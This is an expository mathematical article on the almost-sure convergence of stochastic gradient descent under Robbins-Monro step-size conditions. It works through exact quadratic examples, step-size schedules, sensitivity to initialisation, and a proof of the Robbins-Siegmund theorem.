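# Almost-sure convergence of stochastic gradient descent under Robbins-Monro step sizes, and sensitivity to initialisation

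## SGD, its noise and its step sizes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for minimising a function using only noisy measurements of its slope. It goes back to Robbins and Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), and refined versions are now the standard way to train machine-learning models, including neural networks. A run starts at some point, measures the slope there with some error, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Because the measurements are random, the path is random too. Whether it still converges depends largely on how fast the steps shrink, and theorems from the 1950s onward give conditions under which it does so with probability one. These theorems establish less than they may seem to about how much the limit depends on the starting point (the initialisation).

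### The recursion and its noise

Write $\theta$ for the vector of adjustable parameters and $f(\theta)$ for the loss, the number to make small. Ordinary gradient descent moves against the gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$, the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. SGD does the same with a random estimate $g_n$ in place of the true gradient:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \gamma_n g_n, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

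The positive numbers $\gamma_n$ are the step sizes, which machine-learning practitioners call learning rates.

In machine learning the loss is usually an average over a data set of $N$ examples, $f(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)$, where $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z_i$. The exact gradient requires $N$ gradient computations per step. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) describes the usual way to reduce this work, which is to average the gradients over a random subset of the data, called a mini-batch. If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, this estimate equals the exact gradient on average.

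For example, suppose the data are 1, 2 and 6, there is one parameter $\theta$, and the loss on example $z$ is $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$. Then $f'(\theta) = \theta - 3$, and the minimum is at the data mean, 3. A batch of one example gives the estimate $\theta - 1$, $\theta - 2$ or $\theta - 6$, each with probability one third. The gradient noise, which is the estimate minus the true gradient, is therefore 2, 1 or −3, and it averages to zero. At $\theta = 3$ the true gradient is zero but the estimate is not, so the next step moves $\theta$ away from the minimum by up to $3\gamma_n$. A batch of two different examples cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, from 14/3 to 7/6, and only a batch of all three removes the noise.

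Much training software instead shuffles the data, works through them in order, and then shuffles again. In the example, once 1 and 2 have come up, the next number has to be 6, so the estimate is no longer right on average given the numbers already drawn. Li and Milzarek (2022), in *A Unified Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Optimization Methods*, treat this procedure, called random reshuffling, as a separate method with its own convergence proof.

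### Conditioning on the past, and fair games

The phrase "given what has already happened" needs a definition, because $\theta_n$ is itself random: it depends on all the earlier draws. Let $\mathcal F_n$ stand for everything settled before the $n$-th draw, that is, the starting point and the draws so far. The conditional expectation $\mathbb E[\,\cdot \mid \mathcal F_n]$ averages over the $n$-th draw only and leaves the past as it was. The basic assumption on SGD is then

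$$\mathbb E[g_n \mid \mathcal F_n] = \nabla f(\theta_n),$$

and with $\xi_n = g_n - \nabla f(\theta_n)$ for the gradient noise the recursion becomes

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \gamma_n \nabla f(\theta_n) - \gamma_n \xi_n, \qquad \mathbb E[\xi_n \mid \mathcal F_n] = 0.$$

SGD is gradient descent with added noise $\xi_n$ that has mean zero given the past. Convergence theorems also require a bound on the size of the noise, classically a constant bound on its conditional variance. Li and Milzarek let the bound grow with the loss, $\mathbb E[\|\xi_n\|^2 \mid \mathcal F_n] \le C\,[f(\theta_n) - \bar f\,] + D$, where $\bar f$ is a lower bound on $f$. This relaxation is useful because in plain linear regression the noise grows as the parameters move away from the solution.

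A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value, like a player's fortune in a fair game. In a supermartingale the expected next value is at most the present one, like a player's fortune in a casino, where the house has an edge. By Doob's convergence theorem, the result that matters for SGD, a supermartingale that never drops below some fixed level converges, with probability one, to a finite limit. Intuitively, a fortune can't swing between 10 and 20 forever, because a second player could then join at every 10, leave at every 20, and win without limit at an unfavourable game.

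The loss along an SGD run is nearly a supermartingale because it falls on average at each step, apart from a small expected increase from the noise. Robbins and David Siegmund extended Doob's theorem to such almost-supermartingales, and the first of the two standard convergence proofs relies on their extension.

### What it means for a random sequence to converge

There are several ways for a random sequence $X_n$ to approach a limit $X$, and they are not equivalent.

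- Convergence in expectation (also "in mean"): $\mathbb E|X_n - X| \to 0$. A common variant, convergence in mean square, uses $\mathbb E|X_n - X|^2$.
- Convergence in probability: for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that $|X_n - X| > \varepsilon$ tends to zero.
- Almost-sure convergence: $X_n \to X$ with probability one over the random draws of a whole run.

Convergence in expectation and almost-sure convergence each imply convergence in probability, but neither implies the other. A double-or-nothing game in the lecture notes *Martingales in discrete time* shows that almost-sure convergence does not imply convergence in expectation. A player starts with 1 and stakes everything on a fair coin in every round. The player eventually goes broke with probability 1, so the fortune converges to zero almost surely. But the expected fortune stays at 1, so the fortune does not converge to zero in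 expectation. After twenty rounds, that average comes entirely from the roughly one player in a million who holds 1,048,576.

For the other direction, let $X_n$ be independent, equal to 1 with probability $1/n$ and to 0 otherwise. The expectation is $1/n$, which tends to zero, so the sequence converges to zero in expectation and in probability. But the chance of no spike at all between steps $n+1$ and $2n$ is

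$$\prod_{k=n+1}^{2n}\Bigl(1 - \frac1k\Bigr) = \frac{n}{2n} = \frac12,$$

however large $n$ is. Each doubling of the step count brings a fresh even chance of a spike, so with probability one the spikes never stop. Somebody watching a single run would never see it settle.

Convergence in expectation and in probability describe all possible runs at a fixed step $n$, while almost-sure convergence describes individual runs as $n$ grows. Li and Milzarek want almost-sure results because expectation bounds average over infinitely many runs, whereas a practitioner often runs the algorithm once and keeps the last iterate. The usual bound for SGD on a non-convex loss is weaker than convergence in expectation. After $T$ steps, it limits only the smallest expected squared gradient norm so far, at order $1/\sqrt T$, and Li and Milzarek point out that letting $T$ go to infinity does not imply that the gradient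 converges. Liu and Yuan (2022) observe in *On Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Methods* that the vast majority of published rates are in expectation.

The step after which a run stays close to its limit is random, and almost-sure convergence alone does not bound how late it may come. Almost-sure convergence also allows some runs to converge elsewhere or not at all, provided the total probability of such runs is zero. In the three-number example, a run that drew the 6 every time would converge to 6 instead of 3.

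### The shape of the loss

Theorems about SGD differ mainly in what they assume about the loss $f$. A critical point of $f$ is a point where $\nabla f = 0$. It may be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which $f$ rises in some directions and falls in others. The Hessian is the matrix of second partial derivatives of $f$, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of $f$ along the corresponding eigenvectors.

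The gradient of $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. This bounds how fast the gradient can change, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian, where it exists, lie between $-L$ and $L$.

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph; every critical point of a convex loss is a global minimum. It is strongly convex, with constant $\mu > 0$, if

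$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(y - x) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|y - x\|^2 \quad \text{for all } x, y,$$

which means that it curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction and has exactly one minimiser. The three-number loss is strongly convex with $\mu = L = 1$. The losses of neural networks are in general not convex at all.

### The Robbins-Monro conditions

The classical requirement on the step sizes is a pair of conditions:

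$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty \gamma_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^\infty \gamma_n^2 < \infty.$$

Roughly, the infinite sum lets a run reach the minimum from any distance, and the finite sum of squares keeps the accumulated noise under control. The standard choice is $\gamma_n = c/n$. Among the powers $\gamma_n = n^{-a}$, exactly those with $\frac12 < a \le 1$ satisfy both conditions. A constant step size violates the condition on the squares, and $1/\sqrt n$ just barely violates it. Steps of $1/n^2$ add up to only about 1.64, so a run with bounded gradients can stop well short of the minimum.

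The running total of the step sizes, $\tau_n = \gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_n$, is called algorithmic time and is the natural time variable for comparing SGD with a differential equation. It can grow very slowly even when it tends to infinity. With $\gamma_n = 1/n$, it is about 14.4 after a million steps, and the next million steps add 0.69.

Robbins and Monro designed their method to find the root of an equation $M(x) = \alpha$, where $M(x)$ is the average response to an experiment at level $x$ and the experimenter sees only individual noisy responses. Their rule is $x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n(\alpha - y_n)$, where $y_n$ is the response observed at $x_n$. One of their applications is finding the dose at which a share $\alpha$ of subjects responds. In that case $y_n$ is 1 for a response and 0 otherwise, so the rule lowers the dose after a response and raises it after a non-response, with smaller changes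 as the trial goes on. If $\alpha = 0$ and $M$ is the derivative of a loss, the rule becomes one-dimensional SGD.

Robbins and Monro proved that $\mathbb E(x_n - x^*)^2 \to 0$, where $x^*$ is the root, and hence that $x_n \to x^*$ in probability. They assumed that the responses stay within fixed bounds and that the expected response $M$ never decreases and has positive slope at the root. The result holds for every starting value, as their definition of a consistent procedure requires. This is possible because the equation has only one root.

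The 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro already contains both step-size conditions, one of them in an unfamiliar form. They required $\sum a_n/(a_1 + \dots + a_{n-1}) = \infty$, which is equivalent to $\sum a_n = \infty$ by a theorem of Abel and Dini. Weissmann's historical sketch associates the pair with Julius Blum's 1954 theorem, but Blum's advance was to prove almost-sure convergence, under weaker conditions than the earlier papers had needed, in *Approximation Methods which Converge with Probability one* (1954). Later that year he extended the result to several dimensions in *Multidimensional Stochastic Approximation Methods* (1954). Dvoretzky's *On Stochastic Approximation* (1956) gives the same history, in which Robbins and Monro proved mean-square convergence, Jacob Wolfowitz proved convergence in probability under weaker assumptions, and Blum then proved convergence with probability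 one. Dvoretzky wrote the two sums in their present form and obtained both mean-square and almost-sure convergence from one general theorem.

Robbins and Siegmund published their almost-supermartingale theorem in 1971. Lai and Yuan (2021), in their review *Stochastic Approximation*, use it to prove almost-sure convergence of the Robbins-Monro scheme in a few lines. Karandikar and Vidyasagar (2024), in *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation*, contrast the supermartingale approach with the ODE method, which compares the path of the algorithm with the solution of an ordinary differential equation. The ODE method can handle equations with many solutions, but its theorems typically assume that the iterates stay bounded.

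### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Li and Milzarek prove that $\nabla f(\theta_n) \to 0$ almost surely if the loss has a Lipschitz gradient and a lower bound, the gradient estimates are unbiased and satisfy the noise bound above, and the step sizes are Robbins-Monro. The loss need not be convex. Weissmann shows under similar assumptions that the loss values $f(\theta_n)$ also converge almost surely, to a limit that may differ from run to run. The parameters need not converge, however. For example, the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\theta})$ meets every assumption on $f$ but has no minimum, and its gradient tends to zero as $\theta$ goes to infinity. A logistic classifier on perfectly separable data behaves the same way.

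A strongly convex loss has one minimiser, and Weissmann's notes contain the proof that SGD converges to it almost surely. A convex loss can have many minimisers. For that case, Sebbouh, Gower and Defazio (2020), in *Almost sure convergence rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent and Stochastic Heavy Ball*, prove that a version of SGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) converges almost surely to some minimiser, but they do not determine which. If the loss is not convex, a vanishing gradient alone does not rule out convergence to a saddle or a maximum.

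The clearest way to measure sensitivity to initialisation is a same-noise comparison, in which two runs see the same data in the same order and differ only in where they start. In the three-number example, both runs end at 3. If the loss depends on only the first of two parameters, the second never moves, so starting points that differ by 0.01 in that coordinate lead to end points that differ by the same amount. If the loss has minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, and the noise is negligible, starting points of −0.01 and 0.01 lead to end points 2 apart, a hundredfold magnification. All of these runs converge. The end point in the three-number example doesn't depend on the start because the minimiser is unique, which is an assumption about the loss that no choice of step sizes can guarantee.

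## What each step-size condition does, in a case that can be solved exactly

For a quadratic loss with one parameter, there is an explicit formula for every SGD iterate, and it separates the work of the two Robbins-Monro conditions. Let

$$f(\theta) = \tfrac12 h\theta^2, \qquad h > 0.$$

Here $h$ is the curvature. The minimum is at 0, so $\theta_n$ is also the error. Suppose the gradient estimate is $g_n = h\theta_n + \xi_n$, where the noise terms $\xi_n$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The three-number example has this form, with $h = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 14/3$, if $\theta$ is measured from the data mean.

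### Unrolling the recursion

With this gradient estimate the SGD recursion becomes

$$\theta_{n+1} = (1 - \gamma_n h)\,\theta_n - \gamma_n \xi_n.$$

Each step multiplies the current error by $1 - \gamma_n h$ and adds some fresh noise. After two steps,

$$\theta_3 = (1-\gamma_2 h)(1-\gamma_1 h)\,\theta_1 - (1-\gamma_2 h)\gamma_1\xi_1 - \gamma_2\xi_2,$$

and after $n$ steps,

$$\theta_{n+1} = P_n\,\theta_1 - \sum_{k=1}^n w_{k,n}\,\xi_k, \qquad P_n = \prod_{k=1}^n (1-\gamma_k h), \qquad w_{k,n} = \gamma_k \prod_{j=k+1}^n (1-\gamma_j h).$$

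The start term $P_n\theta_1$ is what remains of the starting error. In the noise term, the draw from step $k$ enters with weight $\gamma_k$, and every later step shrinks it by its own factor. Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2018), in *Lower error bounds for the stochastic gradient descent optimization algorithm*, unroll SGD on quadratics in this way and obtain the mean-square error exactly. Because the draws are independent and have mean zero, all the cross terms average out:

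$$\mathbb E[\theta_{n+1}^2] = P_n^2\,\theta_1^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^n w_{k,n}^2.$$

In a same-noise comparison, two runs that start at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_1'$ have identical noise terms, which cancel when we subtract one run from the other. If the factors are positive, the runs are exactly $P_n|\theta_1 - \theta_1'|$ apart after $n$ steps, so on this loss $P_n$ is the fraction of the initial distance that remains.

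There is another way to read the formula. The recursion sets $\theta_{n+1}$ to a weighted average of the old position, with weight $1-\gamma_n h$, and the noisy value $-\xi_n/h$, with weight $\gamma_n h$. In the three-number example $-\xi_n/h$ is just the number drawn at step $n$, measured from the mean. After $n$ steps the iterate is therefore a weighted average of the start and all the noisy values so far, and the weights add up to one:

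$$P_n + h\sum_{k=1}^n w_{k,n} = 1.$$

### The infinite sum removes the start

Assume for now that $\gamma_k h$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 at every step. Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$,

$$P_n \le e^{-h(\gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_n)} = e^{-h\tau_n},$$

where $\tau_n$ is the algorithmic time. If the step sizes have an infinite sum, $P_n$ tends to zero and the start drops out.

If the sum is finite, the start never drops out. Choose $m$ so large that the step sizes after step $m$ add up to at most $1/(2h)$. A product of factors $1 - x_k$ with $x_k$ between 0 and 1 is at least one minus the sum of the $x_k$, so all the steps after $m$ together shrink the error by at most half. Hence $P_n \ge P_m/2 > 0$ for every later $n$. With $h = 1/4$ and $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, for instance, Euler's product formula for the sine gives

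$$P_\infty = \prod_{k=1}^\infty\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{4k^2}\Bigr) = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64,$$

so 64% of the starting error survives an endless run.

The assumption $\gamma_k h < 1$ excludes some odd cases. A single step with $\gamma_k h = 1$ removes the start completely, whatever the other steps are. A step with $\gamma_k h$ between 1 and 2 overshoots the minimum but still reduces the error, and a step with $\gamma_k h$ above 2 increases it. A schedule that shrinks to zero contains only finitely many such steps, so they multiply the start by a fixed number and cannot stop $P_n$ from vanishing. But that number can be large. With $h = 1$ and steps $10/k$, the first four factors are −9, −4, −7/3 and −3/2, and together they magnify the starting error 126 times. (Step 10 then removes it, since its factor is zero.)

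### Shrinking steps reduce the variance

The noise term has variance $\sigma^2\sum_k w_{k,n}^2$. The weights $w_{k,n}$ add up to at most $1/h$, because of the weighted-average identity, so the sum of their squares is at most the largest weight divided by $h$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_{k,n}^2 \;\le\; \frac1h \max_{k\le n} w_{k,n}.$$

The variance tends to zero if the largest weight on any draw does. Suppose the step sizes tend to zero and have an infinite sum, and pick a late step $m$. If $k > m$, draw $k$ has weight at most $\gamma_k$, which is small because the steps are small by then. If $k \le m$, draw $k$ has weight at most $\gamma_k$ times the product of the factors from $m+1$ to $n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows because the step sizes have an infinite sum. So the largest weight tends to zero, and so does the variance.

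This argument did not need the squared steps to have a finite sum. Steps that tend to zero and have an infinite sum are enough for mean-square convergence on this loss. *Almost Sure Convergence of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with almost-sure convergence, which requires stronger conditions on the steps.

### Square-summability settles individual runs

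Even if the variance tends to zero, a single run can keep making increasingly rare excursions, like a sequence of independent random spikes that occur at step $n$ with probability $1/n$. A finite sum of squared step sizes rules these out, and the proof is short for a quadratic.

Add up the noise with its step sizes but without the later factors:

$$S_n = \sum_{k=1}^n \gamma_k\xi_k.$$

The accumulated noise $\sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k\xi_k$ is a martingale, since each new draw has mean zero given the past. Its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_{k\le n}\gamma_k^2$, which is bounded in $n$ exactly when $\sum_k\gamma_k^2<\infty$. In that case the martingale converges with probability one, by a version of Doob's theorem, so the remaining noise $R_n = \sum_{k\ge n}\gamma_k\xi_k$ tends to zero in almost every run.

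Now subtract it from the iterate. If $z_n = \theta_n - R_n$, the fresh noise cancels and

$$z_{n+1} = (1-\gamma_n h)\,z_n - \gamma_n h\,R_n.$$

The new $z$ is a weighted average of the old $z$ and $-R_n$. Fix any small $\varepsilon > 0$. From some step on, $|R_n| \le \varepsilon$, and then

$$|z_{n+1}| - \varepsilon \le (1-\gamma_n h)\,(|z_n| - \varepsilon).$$

The product of the factors $1-\gamma_n h$ tends to zero because the step sizes have an infinite sum, so $|z_n|$ eventually falls below $2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ was arbitrary, $z_n \to 0$. Because $R_n \to 0$ as well, $\theta_n \to 0$ almost surely.

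### Four schedules compared

The table applies these results to four schedules, with $a$ and $\gamma$ positive constants, every $\gamma_k h$ below 1, and $n$ large.

| Step size $\gamma_k$ | Factor on the start, $P_n$ | Variance of the noise term | Does the classical theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a/k^2$ | tends to a positive number | tends to a positive number | No: the sum is finite |
| $a/k$ | vanishes like $n^{-ah}$ | vanishes, like $1/n$ if $ah > \frac12$ | Yes |
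| $a/\sqrt k$ | vanishes like $e^{-2ah\sqrt n}$, up to a power of $n$ | vanishes, about $a\sigma^2/(2h\sqrt n)$ | No: the squares have an infinite sum |
| constant $\gamma$ | vanishes, equal to $(1-\gamma h)^n$ | tends to $\gamma\sigma^2/(2h(1-\gamma h/2))$ | No: the squares have an infinite sum |

With steps $a/k^2$ a run converges almost surely, but not to the minimum, so checking only whether the iterates settle would not reveal the problem. The iterate can be written as $P_n\bigl(\theta_1 - \sum_{k\le n} \gamma_k\xi_k/P_k\bigr)$, where the sum is again a martingale with bounded variance and so converges to a random limit. In the example with $h = 1/4$ and $a = 1$, the end point is 0.64 times the start plus noise of variance $0.79\,\sigma^2$, of which the first draw contributes $0.72\,\sigma^2$.

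The classical theorem does not cover step sizes $a/\sqrt k$, for which convergence depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. Nguyen and colleagues prove almost-sure convergence if the noise has a bounded moment of some order above two, and they construct noise with only two bounded moments for which the iterates fail to converge.

With constant steps, the effect of the starting point disappears fastest, but the noise never dies down. The variance in the last row agrees with a formula in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026), which contrasts it with $\gamma\sigma^2/(2h)$, the value for a continuous-time model of SGD. In the three-number example, with a constant step of 0.1, the iterates keep fluctuating around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Much neural network training uses steps that do not vanish, and a later section covers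 that case.

### Steps of a/k in detail

The schedule $a/k$ is the only one of the four that meets both conditions, and its behaviour depends heavily on the constant $a$. The logarithm of $1 - ah/k$ is $-ah/k$ plus terms of order $1/k^2$, which have a finite sum. Since $\sum_{k\le n} 1/k$ grows like $\ln n$,

$$P_n \approx C\,n^{-ah},$$

where the constant $C$ depends only on $ah$. For $ah < 1$ it equals $1/\Gamma(1-ah)$, with $\Gamma$ the gamma function.

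The weight of the $k$-th draw is $\gamma_k P_n/P_k$, or about $a\,k^{ah-1}n^{-ah}$. Squaring and adding gives

$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=1}^n w_{k,n}^2 \approx a^2\sigma^2\,n^{-2ah}\sum_{k=1}^n k^{2ah-2}.$$

If $ah > \frac12$, the sum on the right grows like $n^{2ah-1}/(2ah-1)$, and the variance is approximately

$$\frac{a^2\sigma^2}{(2ah-1)\,n}.$$

If $ah = \frac12$, the sum grows like $\ln n$, and the variance falls like $(\ln n)/n$. If $ah < \frac12$, the sum converges, so the variance falls only like $n^{-2ah}$. Most of the variance then comes from the earliest draws, whose effect fades no faster than that of the starting point.

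Jentzen and von Wurstemberger prove matching upper and lower bounds for step sizes $\gamma_k = a/k^\nu$. For $\nu < 1$ the root-mean-square error is of order $n^{-\nu/2}$, whatever $a$ is. For $\nu = 1$ it is of order $n^{-\min(1/2,\,ah)}$, up to an arbitrarily small correction to the exponent. For $\nu > 1$ the error does not tend to zero. Faster decay of the steps therefore improves the rate up to $\nu = 1$, but at $\nu = 1$ the rate is worse if $a$ is too small. Chung had already studied the $a/k$ case in *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (1954), where he found the order of magnitude of the error for suitable steps and proved that the rescaled error is asymptotically normal.

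The best constant is $a = 1/h$, which gives variance $\sigma^2/(h^2 n)$. Once the start has dropped out, the weights on the draws add up to $1/h$, and weights with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The weight $a\,k^{ah-1}n^{-ah}$ is the same for every $k$ exactly when $ah = 1$. A larger $a$ gives more weight to recent draws, and a smaller one to old draws.

Steps that are too small do more harm than steps that are too large. Steps ten times too large ($ah = 10$) eventually multiply the variance by about 5.3, and steps twice too large multiply it by 4/3. Steps five times too small ($ah = 0.2$) slow the rate itself from $1/n$ to $n^{-0.4}$. Flamand and Brunel (2026) note in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the best constant depends on the curvature at the minimiser, which the user seldom knows in advance.

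Flamand and Brunel also describe two phases of a run. Early on, the iterates travel toward the minimiser along a path that depends strongly on the start. Later they fluctuate around the minimiser and no longer depend on the start. On the quadratic, when $ah > \frac12$, the start term is of order $n^{-ah}$ and the noise has a standard deviation of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the start term eventually falls below the noise. In the three-number example with steps $0.8/k$ and a start 100 away from the mean, this takes about 2,000 steps, by which time both are near 0.05. If $ah < \frac12$, both still tend to zero, but they shrink at the same rate, so the effect of the start never becomes negligible relative to the noise.

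### The sample mean

With $h = 1$ and $\gamma_k = 1/k$, SGD computes an average. Suppose the data $z_1, z_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time, as independent draws from the same distribution, and the loss on each is $\frac12(\theta - z)^2$. The recursion is

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \frac1n(\theta_n - z_n) = \Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)\theta_n + \frac1n z_n,$$

and its solution is $\theta_{n+1} = (z_1 + \dots + z_n)/n$. For example, if the first draws from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 are 6, 1 and 2, the iterates are 6, 3.5 and 3. The starting point does not matter at all, since the first step has $\gamma_1 h = 1$ and replaces $\theta_1$ by the first observation. All $n$ draws have weight $1/n$, and the variance is exactly $\sigma^2/n$, as the formula for $a/k$ predicts.

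In this case, almost-sure convergence of SGD is the strong law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of independent draws from a distribution converges to the distribution's mean with probability one.

The martingale proof gives the strong law only for data with finite variance, but the law needs only a finite expected value. Nguyen and colleagues prove a theorem that covers data with a finite moment of some order $p > 1$. It also covers other step sizes, for which the iterate is an unequally weighted average. The theorem does not give the full strong law, because its condition fails at $p = 1$ for steps of $1/k$.

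### A run that hardly moves

The sample mean loses its start in one step because the step constant happens to match the curvature. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, show what happens when it does not. Their loss is $f(x) = x^2/10$, with curvature $h = 0.2$, and there is no noise. A user who believes that the curvature is 1 picks the steps $1/j$, which would be the best choice if that were true. Starting from $x_1 = 1$, the run gives

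$$x_j = \prod_{s=1}^{j-1}\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{5s}\Bigr) \approx 0.86\,j^{-1/5}.$$

The constant 0.86 is $1/\Gamma(4/5)$. The error is 0.55 at $j = 10$, 0.22 at $j = 1000$ and 0.054 at a million. At $j = 10^9$ it is about 0.014, slightly less than the 0.015 that Nemirovski and colleagues report. Halving the error takes 32 times as many steps, and reducing it to 0.001 would take nearly $5 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

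These steps satisfy both Robbins-Monro conditions, so the iterates would still converge almost surely to 0 if we added noise of finite variance. Adding the same noise to two runs would not change the gap between them, so runs that start 1 apart would still be 0.014 apart after a billion steps.

With steps of $5/j$, which match the true curvature, the run reaches the minimum in a single step. Steps of $1/\sqrt j$ also work well without knowledge of the curvature, reducing the error to below four millionths after a thousand steps. Nemirovski and colleagues recommend longer steps of this kind, and average the iterates to reduce the extra noise that the longer steps cause.

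Convergence is even slower at a minimum with no curvature. For $f(x) = x^4$ with steps $1/j$ and no noise, Nemirovski and colleagues show that the error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{\ln j}$. By their lower bound, a run that starts at 1/6 still has more than a fifth of its starting error at $j = 10^9$.

### Several curvatures at once

A quadratic loss in many dimensions splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, with the eigenvalue in place of $h$. They all use the same step sizes, so a constant that works well in one direction can work badly in another.

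Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 0.01. With steps $1/k$, the first step removes the starting error along the steep direction, but along the flat direction $P_n$ falls like $n^{-0.01}$, and 87% of the starting error remains after a million steps. With steps $100/k$, the first step removes the starting error along the flat direction, but along the steep direction the first 49 steps multiply it by about $5 \times 10^{28}$. In exact arithmetic, step 100 removes this error because its factor is zero, but such large growth makes the run impractical.

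The usual remedy is to shift the schedule. For a strongly convex loss with constant $\mu$ and a gradient with Lipschitz constant $L$, Weissmann uses the steps

$$\gamma_k = \frac{c}{\mu(k+s)}, \qquad s = \frac{cL}{\mu}, \quad c \ge 2, \quad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The first step is then $1/L$, small enough for the steepest direction, while later steps approach $c/(\mu k)$, large enough for the flattest. Weissmann proves that the mean-square error is at most of order $1/k$. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, $c = 2$ gives steps of $200/(k+200)$. The first step removes the starting error along the steep direction, and after ten thousand steps less than 0.04% of the starting error remains along the flat direction. This schedule requires the user to know a lower bound on the curvature.

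No schedule helps along a direction with zero curvature. There every factor $1-\gamma_k h$ equals 1, and the recursion reduces to

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_1 - \sum_{k=1}^n \gamma_k\xi_k.$$

Under the Robbins-Monro conditions the sum converges almost surely, so the run converges too. Its limit is the starting point plus a random displacement. With steps $1/k$, the displacement has variance $\sigma^2\pi^2/6$, about $1.64\,\sigma^2$.

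## The Robbins-Siegmund proof of convergence

The explicit formula for SGD on a quadratic loss does not carry over to other losses, because the factor that multiplies the error at each step then depends on the current parameters. Robbins and Siegmund's 1971 theorem does not need such a formula. It uses a single non-negative number that summarises the state of the run, such as the squared distance to the minimiser, and requires this number to fall on average at each step, apart from errors with a finite sum.

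### The theorem

Let $V_n$, $a_n$, $b_n$ and $c_n$ be non-negative random numbers that depend only on what has happened before the $n$-th draw (probabilists call such sequences adapted). Suppose that

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1 + a_n)V_n - b_n + c_n \quad\text{for every } n, \qquad \sum_n a_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_n c_n < \infty,$$

almost surely. Then, almost surely, $V_n$ converges to a finite limit and $\sum_n b_n < \infty$.

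Here $b_n$ is a guaranteed average decrease, $c_n$ is an additive error, and $a_nV_n$ is an error proportional to the current value. If $a_n$ and $c_n$ are zero, $V_n$ is a supermartingale and converges by Doob's theorem. Neither $\sum a_n < \infty$ nor $\sum c_n < \infty$ can be dropped, because each of the following sequences satisfies the inequality but grows without limit. The sequence $V_n = n$ satisfies it with $a_n = 1/n$ and $b_n = c_n = 0$, and $V_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ satisfies it with $c_n = 1/(n+1)$ and $a_n = b_n = 0$.

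The limit of $V_n$ is random in general, and the theorem does not identify it. In proofs about SGD, the limit is identified using the fact that the sum of the $b_n$ is finite.

According to Franci and Grammatico's survey *Convergence of sequences* (2021), the Robbins-Siegmund theorem is the most used convergence result in the stochastic literature. The survey also traces a special case of it to Gladyshev's earlier proof that the Robbins-Monro method converges.

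### The proof

The proof turns $V_n$ into a true supermartingale with a fixed lower bound, applies Doob's theorem to it, and then undoes the changes. Weissmann gives the argument in full. We assume that $V_1$ has a finite expectation, which is automatic if the starting point is fixed.

The factor $1 + a_n$ goes first. Let $A_n = (1+a_1)\cdots(1+a_{n-1})$ be the growth accumulated before step $n$, with $A_1 = 1$, and rescale:

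$$V_n' = \frac{V_n}{A_n}, \qquad b_n' = \frac{b_n}{A_{n+1}}, \qquad c_n' = \frac{c_n}{A_{n+1}}.$$

Since $A_{n+1}$ depends only on the past, it acts as a constant inside the conditional expectation. Dividing the inequality by it gives

$$\mathbb E[V_{n+1}' \mid \mathcal F_n] \le V_n' - b_n' + c_n'.$$

Next, correct for the remaining terms by adding up all the past decreases and subtracting all the past errors:

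$$M_n = V_n' + \sum_{k<n} b_k' - \sum_{k<n} c_k'.$$

When $n$ increases by one, the two sums grow by $b_n'$ and $c_n'$, which cancel the extra terms in the inequality. Therefore $\mathbb E[M_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le M_n$, so $M_n$ is a supermartingale.

Doob's theorem also requires a lower bound. The only negative part of $M_n$ is the accumulated error $\sum_{k<n} c_k'$, which is finite in almost every run but may have no single bound that holds for all runs. We therefore fix a level $K$ and freeze $M_n$ at the first step $n$ for which $c_1' + \dots + c_n' > K$. Because $c_n'$ depends only on the past, the decision to stop at step $n$ does not use the $n$-th draw, so the frozen process remains a supermartingale. It never drops below $-K$, so by Doob's theorem it converges almost surely to a finite limit.

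To remove the stopping, we apply the same argument for each $K = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. The runs in which the frozen process fails to converge have probability zero for each $K$, and so does the union of these countably many sets. If a run outside this union has a finite total error, some $K$ exceeds that total. For this $K$ the process is never frozen, so $M_n$ itself converges.

Adding back the errors, which have a finite sum, shows that $V_n' + \sum_{k<n} b_k'$ converges too. The sum $\sum_{k<n} b_k'$ never decreases and cannot exceed this total, so it converges, and so does $V_n'$. The factor $A_n$ increases to a limit that is at most $e^{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots}$, which is finite. Therefore $V_n = A_n V_n'$ converges, and $\sum_n b_n$ is finite because it is at most the limit of $A_n$ times $\sum_n b_n'$.

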